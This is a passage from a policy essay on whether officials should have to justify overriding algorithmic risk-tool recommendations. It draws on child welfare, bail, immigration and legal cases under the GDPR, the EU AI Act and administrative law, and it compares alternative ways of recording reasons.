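### When the tool or the measure is faulty

The case for the burden depends on the quality of the tool. Call workers in Allegheny County, for example, were right to depart from scores that a glitch had corrupted. The city in the bail study, by contrast, had developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times, and the tool predicted nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. A defender of the burden can't assume that a tool is as good if an office bought it from elsewhere and never checked it.

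Evidence from a randomised trial is less favourable to bail tools. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports the first experiment that randomly varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk assessment, and concludes that the tool's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary. In a later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendations. Making that tool harder to override would probably have led to more needless bail conditions.

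A risk tool can look accurate and still mislead the people using it. *When the Oracle Misleads* (2021) points out that developers usually train these tools to predict what happened to people in the past, although the useful question is what would happen if nobody intervened. In hospital records that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors had recognised the danger and sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records would rate asthmatics as low risk. A doctor who overrode it and admitted an asthmatic would be right, but when the patient recovered, the records would appear to confirm the tool's prediction, so the override would look needless.

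The same problem affects the supervision study. If officers watch someone more closely after an upward override, he may commit fewer crimes, or officers may catch more of those he commits. Either effect could change how accurate the original score appears.

Officials may also have legitimate aims that the measure leaves out. This objection is weakest for bail, since the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues tried several alternative measures. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The share was at least 74% in every group of defendants they examined separately, such as older defendants or those with serious charges. They acknowledge that the comparison would be much harder for sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims.

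The objection is stronger in child welfare. A screener in Allegheny County might investigate a low-scoring family because the children have no beds, and the visit might get them beds. The county's score predicts whether children will be removed from their home. Researchers who judged overrides by that outcome would count hers as a mistake if no court would ever have removed the children.

### Two offices with the same acceptance rate

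An office considering a burden on overrides needs to know whether its staff's overrides do more good than harm, which it can't learn from the acceptance rate. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and staff in each office reject 80. In office A, 60 of the rejected recommendations are wrong and 20 are right. In office B, 20 are wrong and 60 are right. Each office then introduces an override form, which halves its rejections of both wrong and right recommendations.

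| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the form** | | |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 92% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 40 | 80 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 | 60 |
| Total errors | 60 | 140 |
| **After the form** | | |
| Acceptance rate | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 70 | 90 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 | 30 |
| Total errors | 80 | 120 |

The form raises the acceptance rate from 92% to 96% in both offices, but it adds 20 errors in office A and removes 20 in office B. Either office would make 100 errors if staff followed every recommendation. Overrides in office A bring errors below 100, so the form takes away part of that improvement, while overrides in office B push errors above 100, so the form reduces the damage.

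B's staff can tell good recommendations from bad to some extent. Of their 80 rejections, 20 were of wrong recommendations, whereas random rejection would have caught only 8. But the tool is right so often that most of their rejections are still mistaken. If the tool were less accurate, the same staff's overrides might be worth following.

The form might not deter correct and mistaken overrides equally. In office A, correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones by three to one, so the form would help only if it were more than three times as likely to stop a mistaken override as a correct one. In office B, it would help unless it were at least three times as likely to stop a correct override as a mistaken one.

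The result also depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the 100 wrong recommendations in office B were all to leave a family alone when harm would follow, and that a missed harm is three times as bad as a needless investigation, as in the earlier model. Each correct override prevents 3 units of harm, and each mistaken one adds 1. The 20 correct overrides prevent 60 units and the 60 mistaken ones add 60, so the form would make no difference overall. To find out which office it resembles, a county would have to know how cases turned out, including those where staff followed the tool, and decide how much worse one error is than the other.

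### What a log of reasons leaves out

Even if most overrides are mistakes, a few good ones might reveal a fault in the tool, and fixing it would help in every later case. The Home Office says it collects reasons for rejections for this purpose. If office B's 20 correct overrides led a developer to a fault that caused half of the tool's errors, the repair would prevent 50 errors in every 1,000 cases, which is more than the form prevents by discouraging overrides.

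But a log of reasons contains only the errors that someone noticed and took the trouble to report. Office A's staff caught 60 of the 100 errors before the form was introduced, and they report 30 afterwards. The office would have 80 unexplained disagreements to look into if it recorded rejections without asking for reasons, and 40 explained ones if it demanded reasons. Which is more useful depends on how good the explanations are. The doctors in the drug warning example typed almost anything to get past the warning, which suggests that many explanations won't be good.

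The unreported errors also differ from the reported ones. A screener can't report a fault she can't see, such as an old record that misleads both her and the tool, and she won't report every small doubt. A developer who works from the log will therefore learn mostly about strange, conspicuous errors, although ordinary ones may do more harm in total.

Some of the reasons will be wrong, too. In office B, three out of four entries explain why staff rejected a recommendation that was right, so a developer who changed the tool in response could make it worse. If staff mostly override upward, as the federal probation officers did, their reasons will suggest the tool is too lenient. Raising everyone's scores in response would build the staff's caution into the tool.

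Software can add to this bias. Ohio's child welfare record system, Ohio SACWIS, has a screen where a worker records whether policy requires overriding a family's risk level. If she answers yes, the final level becomes "Intensive", and she must tick at least one reason and describe it in up to 2,000 characters before anyone can approve the assessment. If she answers no, the screen disables the other fields and the family keeps its calculated level. The screen therefore collects explanations of why a risk level should be higher, but not of why it was right or too high.

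A log also doesn't show how common a fault is. Forty entries about families with the same surname could mean that the tool confuses nearly all such families or only one in a hundred. To find out, someone would have to count the families with shared surnames whose recommendations staff followed, and check those recommendations for the same fault.

A manager who watches only the number of rejections could wrongly conclude that a new form had improved the tool. In both offices, rejections fall from 80 to 40, but the tool is still wrong 100 times in 1,000. Poland's counsellors also rarely changed a profile, although the algorithm was methodologically unsound.

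## What does the law ask of an official who follows a recommendation?

A rule that discourages overrides can improve or worsen an office's decisions. In Europe it can also affect whether they are lawful, because data protection law restricts decisions that machines make without real human involvement. An official who routinely clicks "accept" may not count as involved.

### When a human decision counts as automated

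Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing a benefit or a job would usually qualify. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Outside these exceptions, whether Article 22 protects someone from a decision depends largely on what counts as "solely" automated.

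Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an office can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person click to approve a decision. A reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles to people, without any actual influence on the result, isn't enough.

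Dana, the invented screener, would formally pass this test because she knows child welfare, can open the file, and has a "reject" button on her screen. The guidelines don't cover how much trouble she may get into for using it.

The Court of Justice of the EU widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had taken the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty under Article 22 would fall only on the bank, which didn't have the information about how the score was produced.

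The court didn't define "strongly", but relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse nearly every applicant whose score is too low. This makes the acceptance rate legally relevant, even though it is ambiguous. The ruling concerned a score that one organisation sold to another, so it is less clear how it applies to a recommendation made within a single office. Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same test to the state employment service's own algorithm and sent the case back to the lower court to find out how far the counsellors actually relied on the predictions.

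Uber cut off drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged them for fraud, and it said that its risk team had reviewed each case. In 2021 a Dutch district court accepted this, partly because two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, and that nobody had talked to the drivers before cutting them off. So a company may have to explain what its reviewers did, even if two of them had to agree.

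### The complaint about IPIC

Privacy International's complaint of August 2025 applies this reasoning to IPIC, the Home Office tool whose users must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Some of the recommended actions, such as removal from the UK, seriously affect migrants, and a decision is automated in law if a human merely passes the recommendation on. The charity claims that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It therefore concludes, in its summary *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be taking solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22.

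The last step is the hardest to prove. A caseworker who reads the file, hesitates and accepts the recommendation because the form is a nuisance has still made a decision. To show that nobody decided, the charity would need evidence of how long caseworkers spend on each case or how often they reject a recommendation, but it has mostly had to rely on manuals.

The Home Office, though, has some trouble showing that caseworkers thought about the cases where they accepted a recommendation, because they give no reason when they accept. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and in the Uber case the court held the lack of an explanation against the company. Requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one would have given the department better evidence.

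The Home Office's known answer came before the complaint, when it gave an assurance in the freedom of information dispute that a person reviews every recommendation that could affect a migrant. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the magazine asked the department for comment, but includes no reply. The Home Office could also argue that officials mostly use IPIC to choose which case to work on next, and that the decision to remove somebody comes later. That argument would be weaker for uses such as changing how a person must report, which affects him almost at once.

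Computer Weekly also reports that the ICO was investigating. Some time after 2 December 2025, Privacy International said in its *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* that it had not yet heard of any decision. The ICO (2026) wrote to ministers in May about its work on automated decision-making in general, and neither it nor Privacy International appears to have announced an outcome on IPIC since.

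The ICO took 18 months to decide an earlier complaint by the charity about GPS tags on people who had arrived by small boat. At that pace, a decision on IPIC would come in early 2027. The earlier case is a poor guide to the result because the ICO didn't have to consider whether a human had really reviewed anything. It found that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive the tags were.

### Britain's new definition

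The complaint relies on the UK's version of Article 22, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten. Under the new text, in effect since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated when nobody played a meaningful part in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

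The definition is close to the one in the 2018 guidelines, but failing to meet it has milder consequences. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the ICO expects employers who automate recruitment to tell candidates about the processing and let them make representations, obtain human review and contest the outcome.

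Nominal review in an ordinary case would therefore no longer by itself make the decision unlawful, provided that the person can get a proper review afterwards. But if the second reviewer also has to justify departing from the tool's recommendation and doesn't have to justify following it, the person has only gained another official with the same reason to agree with the tool.

The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. Privacy International claims that IPIC and the tagging tool process such data, so a finding that human review of their outputs was nominal could still have serious consequences for the Home Office.

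### What the regulators advise

In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) warns that an assessor may have formal authority to go against an algorithm but face obstacles in practice, such as being held to account for mistakes. The authority suggests that training should make staff confident that they can reject a result without negative consequences. It also says that staff should be able to justify their decision whether they accept or reject the result.

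The draft uses Poland as a cautionary example. A trainer who had helped design the profiling tool there advised counsellors not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The duty to type a justification was the same for everybody, but this advice made it threatening.

The authority still accepts that an incorrect decision may have consequences for the assessor, and that the organisation must be able to check the quality of her work. It suggests counting how often assessors reject results, but only as a starting point for further investigation, and acknowledges that monitoring can make people less inclined to question an algorithm. It also suggests planting misleading data or results to see whether assessors notice. Dana's manager would learn more from this test than from the monthly sheet, because the manager would know which recommendations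 should be rejected.

The final version of the Dutch data protection authority's whitepaper on meaningful human intervention came out in July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents it as practical help and leaves open some harder legal questions, such as when the outcome of a process is a "decision". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final text calls for genuine authority to override and for monitoring that includes override rates. Neither account mentions written reasons for departing from a recommendation.

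The authority has also applied the idea of meaningful review to another public body, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that the government may select people for checks automatically, without a special law, if it has examined the risk of discrimination and a human then properly assesses whether the person should face consequences. In a later letter, the authority urged the Belastingdienst to produce a plan by December 2025 for testing whether its selection tools comply with the law. According to the Belastingdienst's summary, one concern was that meaningful human review did not always follow a selection, or that the administration couldn't yet show that it did.

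In a September 2025 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) goes further, advising that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is automated and treat it accordingly. The EDPS also says that operators must not have to fear even unspoken consequences for overriding. An office with Dana's monthly sheet would have trouble meeting that standard. But the EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation, so failing to follow its advice does not in itself break the law.

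### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Data protection law is concerned with whether a human took part in a decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

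These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include many systems for public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The wording of Article 14 allows an override form, since an official who has to fill one in can still reverse the output. A ban on overrides in one direction is harder to defend. Spanish police could raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, and the annex covers tools that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If VioGén counts as AI under the Act, this restriction would seem to conflict with the requirement that officers be able to reverse the output in any situation. The Act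 might not apply to a tool like IPIC if it operated in the EU, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, but the GDPR has no such exemption.

In one case the Act puts the extra burden on following a recommendation. When a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Ignoring the match requires no confirmation. The rule guards against false matches, which could lead to the arrest of the wrong person. Lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing and migration if they consider it disproportionate.

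Making an override legally possible doesn't ensure that people use it well. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Their oversight would satisfy Article 14 if they understood the tool and could reject its advice.

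### Reasons and discretion in administrative law

Older rules about public decisions also apply to officials who use software. Many legal systems require a public body to give reasons to a person it decides against. English law has no such general duty, but statutes impose one for many decisions, and courts often add one when a decision has serious consequences. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an official who ends someone's welfare payments must state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

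The legal duty to explain a decision depends on how the decision affects the person, whereas an override form is required only when the decision departs from the tool's recommendation. If Dana follows a recommendation to investigate a family, her office may owe the family an explanation even though she didn't have to enter one in the software. If she overrides the recommendation and leaves the family alone, she has to enter an explanation for a decision the family is unlikely to complain about.

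An official may also need to give a fuller explanation than "the computer recommended it." In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on software that calculated how much nitrogen a farm or factory would add to nature reserves. It held that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software so that people could challenge decisions based on it.

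A second rule is that when a statute gives an official a choice, she must really make it. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords accepted that a public body may follow a policy, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a court quashed the housing minister's refusal to allow gravel digging because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A county that forbade its screeners to depart from a tool would be in a similar position, but one that asked them to fill in a form to do so probably wouldn't, unless managers punished overrides so reliably that nobody dared to make one.

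But administrative law also supports a one-sided demand for reasons. English courts expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to, since people in the same position should get the same treatment. An official who departs from the policy therefore has much more to explain than one who applies it. If a tool only applies published rules, an override form may just record the explanation that courts already expect.

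This defence depends on the tool expressing a policy. A score that estimates a child's risk of removal is a prediction, and a screener who disagrees with it is disputing a fact about one family. The defence also depends on people being able to read the policy. *Lumba* (2011) concerned a secret Home Office policy of detaining nearly all foreign prisoners after their sentences, although the published policy favoured release. Officials had concealed the real basis for detention by giving reasons taken from the published policy, and the UK Supreme Court found the detentions unlawful.

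### Reasons for agreeing with a score

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, puts the burden of justification on the official who follows a recommendation. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that New York's parole board also uses, rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the tool's maker kept its formula secret.

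The court upheld the sentence but set conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who consults it must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also include a warning to judges about the tool's weaknesses, including that it is based on data about groups and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

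The requirement makes a judge write down something besides the score, which is more than most offices require of officials who follow a recommendation. But it is fairly easy to satisfy, because criminal cases nearly always offer other grounds for a severe sentence, and a judge can list them after the score has already influenced him. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but no one could test it. If he had settled on a provisional sentence before seeing the score, it could have been compared with the final one.

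Justice Shirley Abrahamson would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The court's requirement covers only what supports the sentence, so a judge can comply without considering whether the score was wrong.

### How software shapes the record

A court reviewing an official's decision usually sees only what is on file, and software often determines what the file contains. The US Social Security Administration required the state examiners who made the first decisions on disability benefits to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). The tool led them through the legal test in order, starting with whether the claimant was working and how severe the impairment was, and ending with whether the claimant could do his old job or any other. It then produced a Disability Determination Explanation, which set out the analysis behind the allowance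 or denial.

eCAT didn't recommend an outcome, so examiners had nothing to override, and it asked for the same analysis either way. That makes it fairer than an override form. The file is also more useful to a claimant, because his lawyer can look for the step that went wrong.

The program still affected what the file contained. It divided the examiner's thinking into the agency's steps and fields, so a reason that fitted one of them was easier to record than a concern about the claimant as a whole, such as that he could do each task but perhaps not five days a week. A reader could also mistake a complete form for careful thought, since text under every heading doesn't show whether the examiner considered each question or filled in the boxes at the end to match a conclusion she had already reached.

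The document also stays in the claim file. If the claimant asks for a hearing, an administrative law judge makes a fresh decision, but for newer claims she must explain how persuasive she finds the medical opinions from the earlier stages. If the case then reaches a federal court, the court reviews the judge's reasons against that file.

Courts sometimes recognise text that came from a template. In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), a federal appeals court reviewed a decision containing a stock paragraph that the agency had supplied to its judges. The paragraph rejected a claimant's account of her pain wherever it conflicted with the agency judge's finding about what work she could do. Judge Richard Posner pointed out that this was backwards, since the agency's judge should have considered the pain before deciding what work she could do. The court sent the case back. But the paragraph had been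 appearing in decisions for years, and a claimant without a lawyer would probably not have spotted the problem.

If a screen inserted such a paragraph whenever Dana clicked "accept", her recorded reasons for following a recommendation would look as full as her reasons for overriding one. A court would then have to use other evidence, such as the time she spent on the file, to work out whether any of the reasons for following were her own.

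### Does any of these rules forbid the asymmetry?

None of these rules forbids an office to require reasons only from people who override. Under Article 22 and its British replacement, a one-sided requirement is evidence that review may be nominal, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else is known about the office. Suppose an office overrides 1% of recommendations, allows three minutes for each case and has reprimanded two people for overriding. The requirement would then help to show that staff had no real authority. It would show very little in an office that overrides 15% of recommendations and whose managers discuss the reasons with the staff who wrote them.

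The law becomes stricter as the burden on overriding approaches a ban. Blocking overrides would probably breach Article 14 once it applies, and would amount to surrendering discretion in English law if the statute gave the choice to the official. There is no agreed point short of a ban at which the burden becomes too heavy, and no court appears to have ruled on an override form by itself. The closest case concerned Poland's system, where the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling in 2018, but on the ground that its rules should have been in a statute instead of a ministerial regulation.

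## What other ways of recording reasons exist, and what would each cost?

The law neither forbids override forms nor specifies what should replace them, so an office that is unhappy with its form has to design an alternative. Some alternatives change how much effort it takes to disagree with the recommendation, some change how much blame officials face if they disagree and are wrong, and others change how well officials judge the case. Almost none has been tested in a trial in a public office.

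### Reasons for every decision

Suppose Dana's office decides 60 reports in a day, following the tool on 55 and overriding it on 5. An asymmetric rule requires 5 written reasons, and a rule covering every decision requires 60. At three minutes per reason, the asymmetric rule takes 15 minutes of writing and the broader rule takes three hours.

In the earlier model, requiring a reason for either decision adds 0.2 to the effort on both sides of Dana's comparison. The additions cancel out, so her threshold for investigating returns to 25%. This works only if both kinds of reason take the same effort. If the software accepts "agree with tool" as a reason, following might add only 0.05 while overriding still adds 0.2. Dana would then defer to the tool between about 21% and 29%, a band only a quarter narrower than before.

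It might be better to ask staff what in the file counts most against their decision, since "agree with tool" doesn't answer that question. Staff would no doubt find stock answers to it too. The closest evidence is the flight simulator experiment, in which students who were held accountable for their overall performance made fewer errors, but unlike staff, they weren't filling in sixty boxes a day.

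In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, which would be an asymmetric rule if it were the only requirement. But the ICO also expects a log of human review decisions and what reviewers considered in making them. According to *Automated decision making*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon on the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement counts only if a person assesses every decision, and organisations should keep clear records of how and when that happened. Such a record could be much shorter than a written reason.

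Requiring reasons for every decision does little to reduce the blame for a wrong override, although a colleague who followed a bad recommendation would also have some reasoning on file.

### Reasons for a random sample

The office could instead ask officials to give a reason for one decision in ten, picked at random by the software, whether they followed or overrode the tool.

| Who must give a reason | Reasons per day | For overrides | For followed recommendations | Time, at three minutes each |
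|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who override | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Everybody | 60 | 5 | 55 | 3 hours |
| A random 10% | 6 | 0.5 on average | 5.5 on average | 18 minutes |

Requiring reasons in a sample of cases, with overrides and acceptances equally likely to be chosen, takes three minutes more than the asymmetric rule and gives the office reasons from people who followed the tool. The software has to show whether a case was sampled only after the official has decided it, because otherwise officials could read only the sampled cases carefully. An official who accepted a recommendation without opening the file would then have to open it or make up a reason.

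But the office would learn much less about overrides, because on 58% of days the six sampled cases would include none. If it required explanations for three overrides and three acceptances a day, each override would have a 60% chance of selection and each acceptance about 5%, so most of the asymmetry would return. An office that relies on overrides to find faults in its tool therefore has to accept some pressure to conform or wait longer for the evidence.

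Dana would still have to assess all 60 cases even if reasons were required for only a sample. Burges Salmon reports that under the ICO's draft, ad hoc spot checks by a human are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

### The official's own view first

To counter automation bias, an office could also have officials record a provisional decision before the software shows its recommendation. Green lists this among the promising ways to improve human oversight, but doubts that design or training can fix oversight completely.

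The entry takes only seconds, but Dana has to read the file without help, so an office that bought the tool to save reading time saves less of it.

In return, the office gets a record of people changing their minds. Suppose Dana's office at first disagrees with the tool in 12 of the 60 cases, then overrides it in 5 and gives way in 7. The office could ask for a reason in all 12. Someone who gave way might write "I had missed the 2019 referral", which is a good reason. Nobody will write that they gave way to avoid arguing with a supervisor, but a manager who saw seven thinly explained cases a day would know where to look.

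Officials could get around this by entering whatever they expect the tool to recommend. They would have some reason to, because a provisional view can embarrass them later. If Dana follows the tool instead and it turns out to be wrong, the file will show that she had the right answer and abandoned it.

### Reasons for decisions that harm the person

An office can require reasons only for decisions that go against the person concerned, as New York does when its parole board denies release despite a low risk score. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the opposite pattern in recruitment, where a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. A rule requiring a reason for each rejection would make the manager look at the second candidate too.

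The effect depends on whether the burden applies to all harmful decisions or only to harmful overrides. If Dana bears a burden of 0.2 for every investigation, she investigates above 30% whatever the tool recommends. That removes the deference, but she leaves more doubtful cases alone and misses more harms. If she bears the burden only when she investigates against the tool's advice, her threshold is 30% in those cases and 25% in the others, which leaves half of the original band.

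Officials may need a push away from harsh decisions. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But the pretrial officers in the bail study needed a supervisor's approval to override, and they still did so mostly towards harshness. Requiring reasons for adverse decisions may add little paperwork, because public bodies often have to give them anyway.

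In child welfare, it is hard to say which decision is harmful. An investigation may frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, but closing the report may leave a child with someone who hits her. A parole applicant's interests are much easier to identify.

### A blind second look

None of these records shows how often officials follow a wrong recommendation. An office could estimate this by taking some of the cases where officials followed the recommendation and having a second official decide them without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

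A tenth of the 55 cases followed each day is five or six files. If each takes 20 minutes to read, that is nearly two hours of work a day, much more than a sample of written reasons would take. After 20 working days the office would have 110 second opinions. If the second official disagreed in 11 of them, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 6% and 17%.

Two good screeners will often reach different decisions on the same file without any tool, so disagreement isn't the same as error. The office would need to know how often that happens. If two unaided screeners disagree in 10% of cases, the result is no evidence that the tool is causing errors. Two screeners may also agree because they both missed the same thing.

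Planted errors, like those the Dutch data protection authority suggests, avoid this difficulty. The ICO's toolkit lists a similar test, "mystery shopping", as an option. But someone has to make sure that no planted recommendation harms a real family. If managers use either exercise to discipline people, staff will treat it as one more thing to be careful about.

### Protection from discipline

An office could promise not to punish an official whose override turns out badly, as long as she wrote down a sensible reason at the time. This would reduce blame, which distorts decisions more than form-filling does in the earlier model.

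How much it helps depends on who would have blamed the decision-maker. With an extra loss of 2 for a wrong override, Dana followed the tool whenever she put the risk between 17% and 50%. If half of that loss came from her employer, and the employer credibly promised not to impose it, she would still follow the tool between 20% and 40%.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives an example of blame that an employer can't remove. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind it insists that its score, NarxCare, isn't meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, whatever her hospital has promised. In discussing police use of facial recognition, the paper suggests that regulators might decide how much job security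 human reviewers should have, even when they act as whistleblowers.

A promise to protect officials who override the tool for a sensible reason could be hard to keep. It protects poor overrides along with good ones, and after a child dies, a manager will be tempted to decide that the reason wasn't sensible. The office would have to settle in advance what counts as a sensible reason. The promise should also cover officials who followed the tool thoughtfully, or following it would become riskier for them than overriding it. Nobody seems to have tested whether staff believe such promises.

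### An alarm at both ends

Managers usually worry when staff override a tool too often. They could also look into suspiciously high acceptance rates, which would take almost no extra work because the software already has the numbers.

An alarm for zero overrides has to cover a long enough period. If four screeners share the 60 daily cases equally and each overrides one in twelve, each will have no overrides on about 27% of days, so a daily alarm would go off often. Over 20 days, a screener would decide 300 cases and override about 25, so a total of zero would be unlikely to happen by chance.

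How often people agree with an algorithm is harder to interpret. Green notes that under guidance from European data protection authorities and the ICO, decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. He objects that this makes regular disagreement a sign of good oversight, although people tend to override algorithms badly. He argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides before anyone trusts it, the office using it should improve it or stop using it.

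That is a good argument against a quota of overrides, but a weaker one against an alarm that only prompts someone to read a few files. Staff who know about the alarm may still reject a couple of harmless recommendations each month to avoid triggering it. Green himself wants agencies to track overrides, for example to look for racial disparities. People also don't agree on what good human involvement looks like. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

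### Making the institution justify the tool

All seven options leave the individual official as the main safeguard, which Green thinks is the underlying mistake. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty, all proposed or enacted laws, restricted decisions made solely by machine. Another 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and ten of these concerned American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven required human input to be "meaningful", but none defined the word precisely.

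Green doubts that people can do what these policies ask, and he also argues that the policies do harm. Because they look reassuring, they make it easier to adopt a bad tool and to blame the person using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology. Green replies that the chief had chosen to use a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

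Green would make the agency justify the tool before anyone uses it. The agency would write a report showing that an algorithm is suitable for this kind of decision, that the tool is trustworthy, and that its staff can oversee it. The last point would need evidence from experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

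Under this proposal, an override form would itself need evidence. Green mentions written justifications and supervisor approval as practices that future research should evaluate, but that research is still missing. An office that had to meet his standard today would struggle to defend a form required only for overrides, and nearly as much to defend the alternatives.

One objection to the proposal is that staff keep making unaided decisions while an agency gathers evidence, and research on prediction suggests these decisions are often worse. Agencies can also write boilerplate as easily as caseworkers can, and a city council may not notice. Finally, Green's pessimism about staff rests partly on laboratory studies. He acknowledges that workers in Allegheny County were able to override many of their tool's errors, but gives this less weight than the evidence that supports his view.

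Crootof and colleagues agree with much of this but would question whether better decisions are the only test. They list nine roles that a person might play alongside an algorithm, which include correcting errors but also giving reasons, treating people with dignity, and slowing a process down. A judge who adds nothing to a tool's accuracy could still be worth keeping for one of these other roles.

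### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof and colleagues object when lawmakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something and simply add a human. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining a human and an algorithm creates new problems, such as confusion when control passes from one to the other. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should decide.

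They advise stating what the person is there to do and then regulating everything that affects whether she can do it, including the screen, her training, her workload and her employer's incentives. American railway rules come closest to this. Designers of automatic train control must involve the driver periodically, give her timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why, and use no more than seven colors on the display. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can compare them with what happens in service.

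Dana's office could easily adopt that last rule. If it assumes that screeners will catch half of the tool's errors, it should record that assumption and test it with blind second reviews. It would also have to consider the override form together with the monthly sheet and the caseload, since removing only one of them might achieve little. If the office says Dana is there to correct errors, it is hard to see why correcting one should be the only action on her screen that takes extra work.

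Crootof and colleagues concede that this kind of regulation is expensive and that their examples, which also include nuclear reactors and medical devices, come from fields where failure can kill. Counting train crashes is easier than telling whether a screener has protected a family's rights. They accept that including a person may not always be worth the effort, and that audits or a right to contest the decision might work better.

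### What counts as overriding a summary?

Every rule so far depends on the tool making a recommendation. Many offices are now adopting software that writes text, which may not include a recommendation to reject.

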